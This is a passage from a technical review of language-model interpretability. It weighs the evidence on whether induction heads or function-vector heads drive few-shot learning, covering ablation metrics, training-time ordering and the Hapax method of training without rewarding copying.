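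The most natural explanation is that a few heads with both high induction scores and high function-vector scores caused much of the damage in earlier ablation studies. Crosbie and Shutova didn't check for such heads. The experiment that excludes them shows that induction heads without strong function-vector scores matter little on these tasks. It doesn't show that induction is irrelevant in the excluded heads. If a head both matches earlier tokens and represents the task, the matching may be how it finds the right information.

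The comparison is also biased towards function-vector heads. A head must change the model's answers to few-shot questions to get a high function-vector score, but it only has to attend to the right place on random tokens to get a high induction score. Using different tasks for the final test doesn't remove this bias. A fairer comparison would choose induction heads by their effect on copying, then test both groups on new tasks.

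Function-vector heads also differ in their effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* finds that some candidate heads in three Pythia models make the correct answer less likely. That study chose heads by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples, so this may be less of a problem for a score that rewards only heads that make the correct answer more likely.

### Why the metric changes the answer

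The ranking reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured how much the loss fell between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, even with the exclusion. The gap narrowed as the models got larger.

Copying raises the score because the model has more earlier text to copy from at later positions. Suppose a model could correctly copy 10% of the tokens at position 50 and 30% at position 500, and each correct copy reduced the loss by 2 nats. Copying alone would then produce a score of 0.4 nats, even if the model couldn't learn anything from examples.

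Because the score is a difference, it also misses damage that is the same throughout a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* shows this in an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. When 9% of heads were removed, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, even late in the text. But the harm from removing function-vector heads stayed roughly level after the first tokens, so most of it cancelled out, while the harm from removing induction heads grew with position. In that study, few-shot performance improved during training, but the loss-based score fell because the models' predictions improved faster for early tokens than for late ones.

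Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt can therefore both be right about what they measured.

### Do function-vector heads need induction heads first?

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. This order fits the role changes described earlier, from induction head to function-vector head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads were strong. This is one of the better arguments that induction contributes early in training, although the timing is approximate because each model had only eight checkpoints.

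Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, and that the model replaces them because function-vector heads work better. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They also suggest that function-vector heads combine induction with a second mechanism, and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more kinds of position. This fits the ablation results less well, because function-vector heads without strong induction scores still had a large effect when ablated.

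They proposed testing the first idea by removing induction heads during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (originally titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*) describes an attempt to do roughly this in a 160-million-parameter model. Whenever a head's prefix-matching score passed 0.3, the researchers reset its weights to random values. The model then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual, and the researchers concluded that they had to change the training objective.

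### Training without a reward for copying

The Hapax method leaves the training text unchanged but ignores the model's error on any token that an induction head could predict. In the sequence A B C A B, it ignores the second B because the pair A B has already occurred, but it counts the second A because no earlier pair predicts it. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored the error on 31.7% of the tokens.

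Excluding the error on tokens that copying would predict correctly removes the reward for copying and also teaches the model to avoid it. Wherever the error still counts, the correct token has never followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token, so copying an earlier continuation is always wrong.

After 5,000 training steps, the Hapax model continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the reduced training signal doesn't explain the difference. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten highest-scoring Hapax heads made the right token less likely.

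The researchers then tested the finished models with five examples on 34 tasks that require more than selecting a word from the question, such as translating or naming a capital city. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also tested the models on each task with the right answer kept out of the examples.

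| Test | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Sentiment, standard prompts | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, right answer kept out of the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Choosing the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |

On average, the Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one on standard prompts, and both models improved on these tasks at similar points in training. Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and removing them hurt performance more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. A model therefore does not need to develop strong induction heads first to do well on these tasks or to form function-vector heads.

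The second row overstates the Hapax model's advantage. When the right answer is excluded from a sentiment prompt, all five examples have the wrong label. The ordinary model nearly always fails, probably because it copies that label, while the Hapax model has learned to avoid repeating what followed earlier colons. This bias may matter less for tasks such as forming the past tense, where each example has a different answer. There the Hapax model scored 78.2% and the ordinary model 55.3%.

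The Hapax model never stopped copying entirely, so some minimum of induction might have been enough to help other heads form. By the end of training, its accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. A stricter version also ignored tokens that resembled a copy, which excluded 52.5% of the text. Copying fell by 89%, and accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% on standard prompts. Few-shot learning may therefore need some induction, but it is equally possible that the stricter rule removed too much other useful training signal, which is what the researchers believe.

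A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. These results still concern what a model *can* learn without much copying, not what an ordinary model uses. Removing two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, whereas the Hapax models lost accuracy more gradually. An ordinary model may rely on parts of the induction circuit for tasks that another model learns to do without them.

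The researchers also recalculated the loss-based score using only tokens that induction couldn't predict. The ordinary model then showed no sudden improvement and no longer differed significantly from the Hapax model. This suggests that the sharp rise in the score during the phase change mostly reflects copying.

### The share claim that survives

If an induction head is defined as one that finds an earlier match and copies what followed, the evidence suggests that induction heads do not account for most few-shot learning in larger models. There is much stronger support for the narrower claim that they contribute heavily when the answer is already in the prompt. This includes copying a list and probably also choosing between "Foo" and "Bar", since both labels appear among the examples. The evidence for the second case would be stronger if someone repeated the pattern tasks while leaving function-vector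 heads intact.

One reply is that literal matching is too narrow a definition of induction, because induction heads in large models can take part in more flexible computations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3". Path patching revealed a circuit arranged like an induction circuit, but its later heads write the rule "add one" instead of copying a token. Several heads each contribute part of the rule, and the paper reports signs of the same mechanism in Llama and Mistral models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* also reports that induction heads attend to their targets less accurately after the removal of other heads that infer the wider context.

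This is a reasonable case for a family of related mechanisms. But a head that writes "add one" doesn't raise the logit of the token it attends to, so it doesn't fit the claim about output. Counting it as an induction head would also require a new way to find such heads, because an attention stripe on repeated random tokens doesn't show whether a head can write a rule.

How much a model's few-shot learning relies on induction heads can also depend on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, and with another that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy than induction heads did. But when the researchers removed larger numbers of induction heads and left the top function-vector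 heads intact, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot accuracy than the ordinary one. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in its original four layers.
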